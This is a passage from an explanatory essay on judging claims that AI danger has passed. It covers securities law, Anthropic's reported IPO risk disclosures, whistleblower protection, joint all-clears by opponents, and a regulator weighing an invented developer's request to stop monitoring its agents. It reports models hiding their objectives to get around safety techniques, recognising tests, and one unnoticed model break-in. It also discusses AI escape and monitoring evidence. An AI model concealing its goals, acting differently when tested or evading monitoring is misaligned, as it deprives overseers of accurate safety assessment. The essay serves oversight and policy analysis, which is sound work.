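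Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Investors can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company is liable even if the mistake was innocent, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated properly.

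A company can also break this law by stating a sincere opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. A company whose prospectus said "We believe our models are safe" could be liable if it had not mentioned that its own safety team disagreed. This rule is unusually well suited to dealing with motivated reasoning, because investors don't have to prove that anybody lied.

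However, the law protects only investors, not everyone else who might be harmed. Courts judge whether an uncertain event is important enough to disclose by weighing its probability and size. Most investors would ignore a 0.1% chance that their company causes a catastrophe and they lose their money, but the rest of the world might consider that chance intolerable. Nobody could sue if everyone died, and investors who sue under this part of the law can recover at most the price at which the company offered the shares, which would total about $81 billion for Anthropic's offering.

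### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked how lawyers would word a warning about the end of civilization. The newsletter The State of AI had expected them to describe the danger in terms of more familiar risks. It thought playing the danger down might be the more dangerous choice, because Evan Hubinger had already publicly contradicted any such reassurance.

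In the end, Anthropic did warn in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that a draft described models' awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

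Anthropic also admitted that it might release a model too early. It has to decide when it has tested a model enough, and IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told investors it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover.

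Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the filing still played down the danger "quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that the filing understated how much Anthropic was willing to sacrifice for safety.

He has a good point about the wording. A technology "could" pose an existential risk even if the chance is one in a million, but Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who read only "could" would have a very different picture of the risk from one who knew his estimate. But the estimate was already public, and a company can reasonably hesitate to put a guess like that in a legal document.

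Securities law seems to have weakened the incentive somewhat. Anthropic's website for the share sale opened with the benefits of AI, while the filing, over which it could be sued, had more than 90 pages of risks. But the same law makes such warnings weaker evidence of what a company believes, because listing a risk is easy and leaving one out can lead to expensive lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The shares still ended their first day 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

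The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders who thought the company was being reckless could sell or sue, but could not outvote them.

### Protected dissent

Employees often know that an all-clear is premature before anyone else does. They are more likely to speak if they won't lose their jobs or shares for it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers to retaliate when employees who work on the most serious risks report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

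Companies may resist whistleblower protections while supporting oversight in general. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, relays a critic's accusation that Anthropic lobbied against such protections. But Anthropic endorsed the California law, which contains some of them.

Whistleblower protection helps only people who know something worth reporting. An employee who works on sales, or on one small part of a model, may not know that a safety test went badly. Companies have good reason to restrict information that spies and competitors want, but each restriction also reduces the number of people who could contradict a false all-clear. Employees also can't report incidents that nobody has noticed, such as the break-in by one of Anthropic's models that the company missed for about seven months.

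Dissenters also need someone who will act on what they say. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued that the weather was too cold to launch and explained the relevant data to NASA. Their own managers overruled them, and the launch went ahead.

### Agreement between opponents

An all-clear would be much more convincing if people who gain from saying that the danger continues also signed it. The interested announcer in the earlier example declares a danger over in 98% of safe cases and 70% of unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign group that raises money by warning about the danger agrees that it is over in only 60% of safe cases and 3% of unsafe ones. If they make their mistakes independently, both will give the all-clear in 59% of safe cases and 2% of unsafe ones. A joint statement should then raise a listener's belief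 in safety from 50% to about 97%, even though neither party is impartial.

The drawback is that they fail to agree in 41% of safe cases. If the campaigners would agree in only 5% of safe cases, a rule that required their signature would keep the restraint in place in nearly all of them. The campaigners might refuse in order to protect their funding, or demand something unrelated in return for signing.

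Disagreement can last even when both sides are trying to end it. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI risk, and had them spend weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. The typical worried participant initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and finished at 20%. The typical sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.12%. A government that needed both groups to agree before declaring an all-clear could not have declared one after these discussions.

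One remedy is to have the opponents agree on a test before anyone knows the result, while both sides still think they might win. Another is to put a time limit on the veto. After a year, for example, anyone who still refused to sign would have to say what evidence would change their mind, and a neutral panel would decide whether that demand was reasonable. Each side would then try to influence the choice of panel.

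### How to judge an announcement

Suppose an invented developer called Larkfield announces that "the risk of our models escaping human control is behind us". It will therefore stop having people monitor its AI agents, which costs it $300 million a year. It reports that its newest model went through 10,000 simulated emergencies without trying to escape. An auditor that Larkfield chose and paid has confirmed the result. A regulator, which began 30% sure that the danger had passed, has to decide whether to allow the change. It could work through the announcement like this:

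1. Compare the claim with the restraint it would remove. Larkfield is talking about all its models, but it tested only one. The test might show that this model's behaviour is under control, but if human monitoring helps to keep it there, this is no reason to stop monitoring.
2. Ask how likely the company would be to make the announcement if it were false. Larkfield would save money and its agents would work faster. If it is like the interested announcer in the earlier example, its word is 1.4 times as likely in a safe case as in an unsafe one, and should raise the regulator's confidence from 30% to about 38%.
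3. Examine the evidence directly. With no escapes in 10,000 tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If Larkfield's agents carry out a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 300 attempts a day. The regulator also needs to know whether the model recognised the tests, how many other tests Larkfield ran, and whether it set its standard for passing before or after it saw the results.
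4. Find out who chose and paid the auditor, and what the auditor could see and publish. If this auditor is about as reliable as those in Gujarat's old system, its approval should raise the regulator's confidence to about 48%. An auditor as reliable as those in the new system would raise it to about 81%.
5. Look for people who could contradict the claim. Silence from Larkfield's staff is reassuring only if they have seen the results and can speak safely. An insurer's willingness to cover escapes without human monitoring would be good evidence, and so would agreement from a critic with full access.
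6. Decide how much confidence the change requires. If wrongly ending the monitoring would be 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the regulator needs to be 95% sure.

The calculation is rough and probably too generous to Larkfield. The company and its auditor relied on the same 10,000 tests, so the regulator should not count their statements as fully separate evidence.

On this evidence, the regulator should refuse. It could still let Larkfield stop monitoring agents that have no internet access and do only low-risk work, as long as the company agreed in advance which incidents would require it to resume monitoring. To get permission to stop monitoring its other agents, Larkfield could ask the regulator to assign a different auditor with enough access to look for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested.
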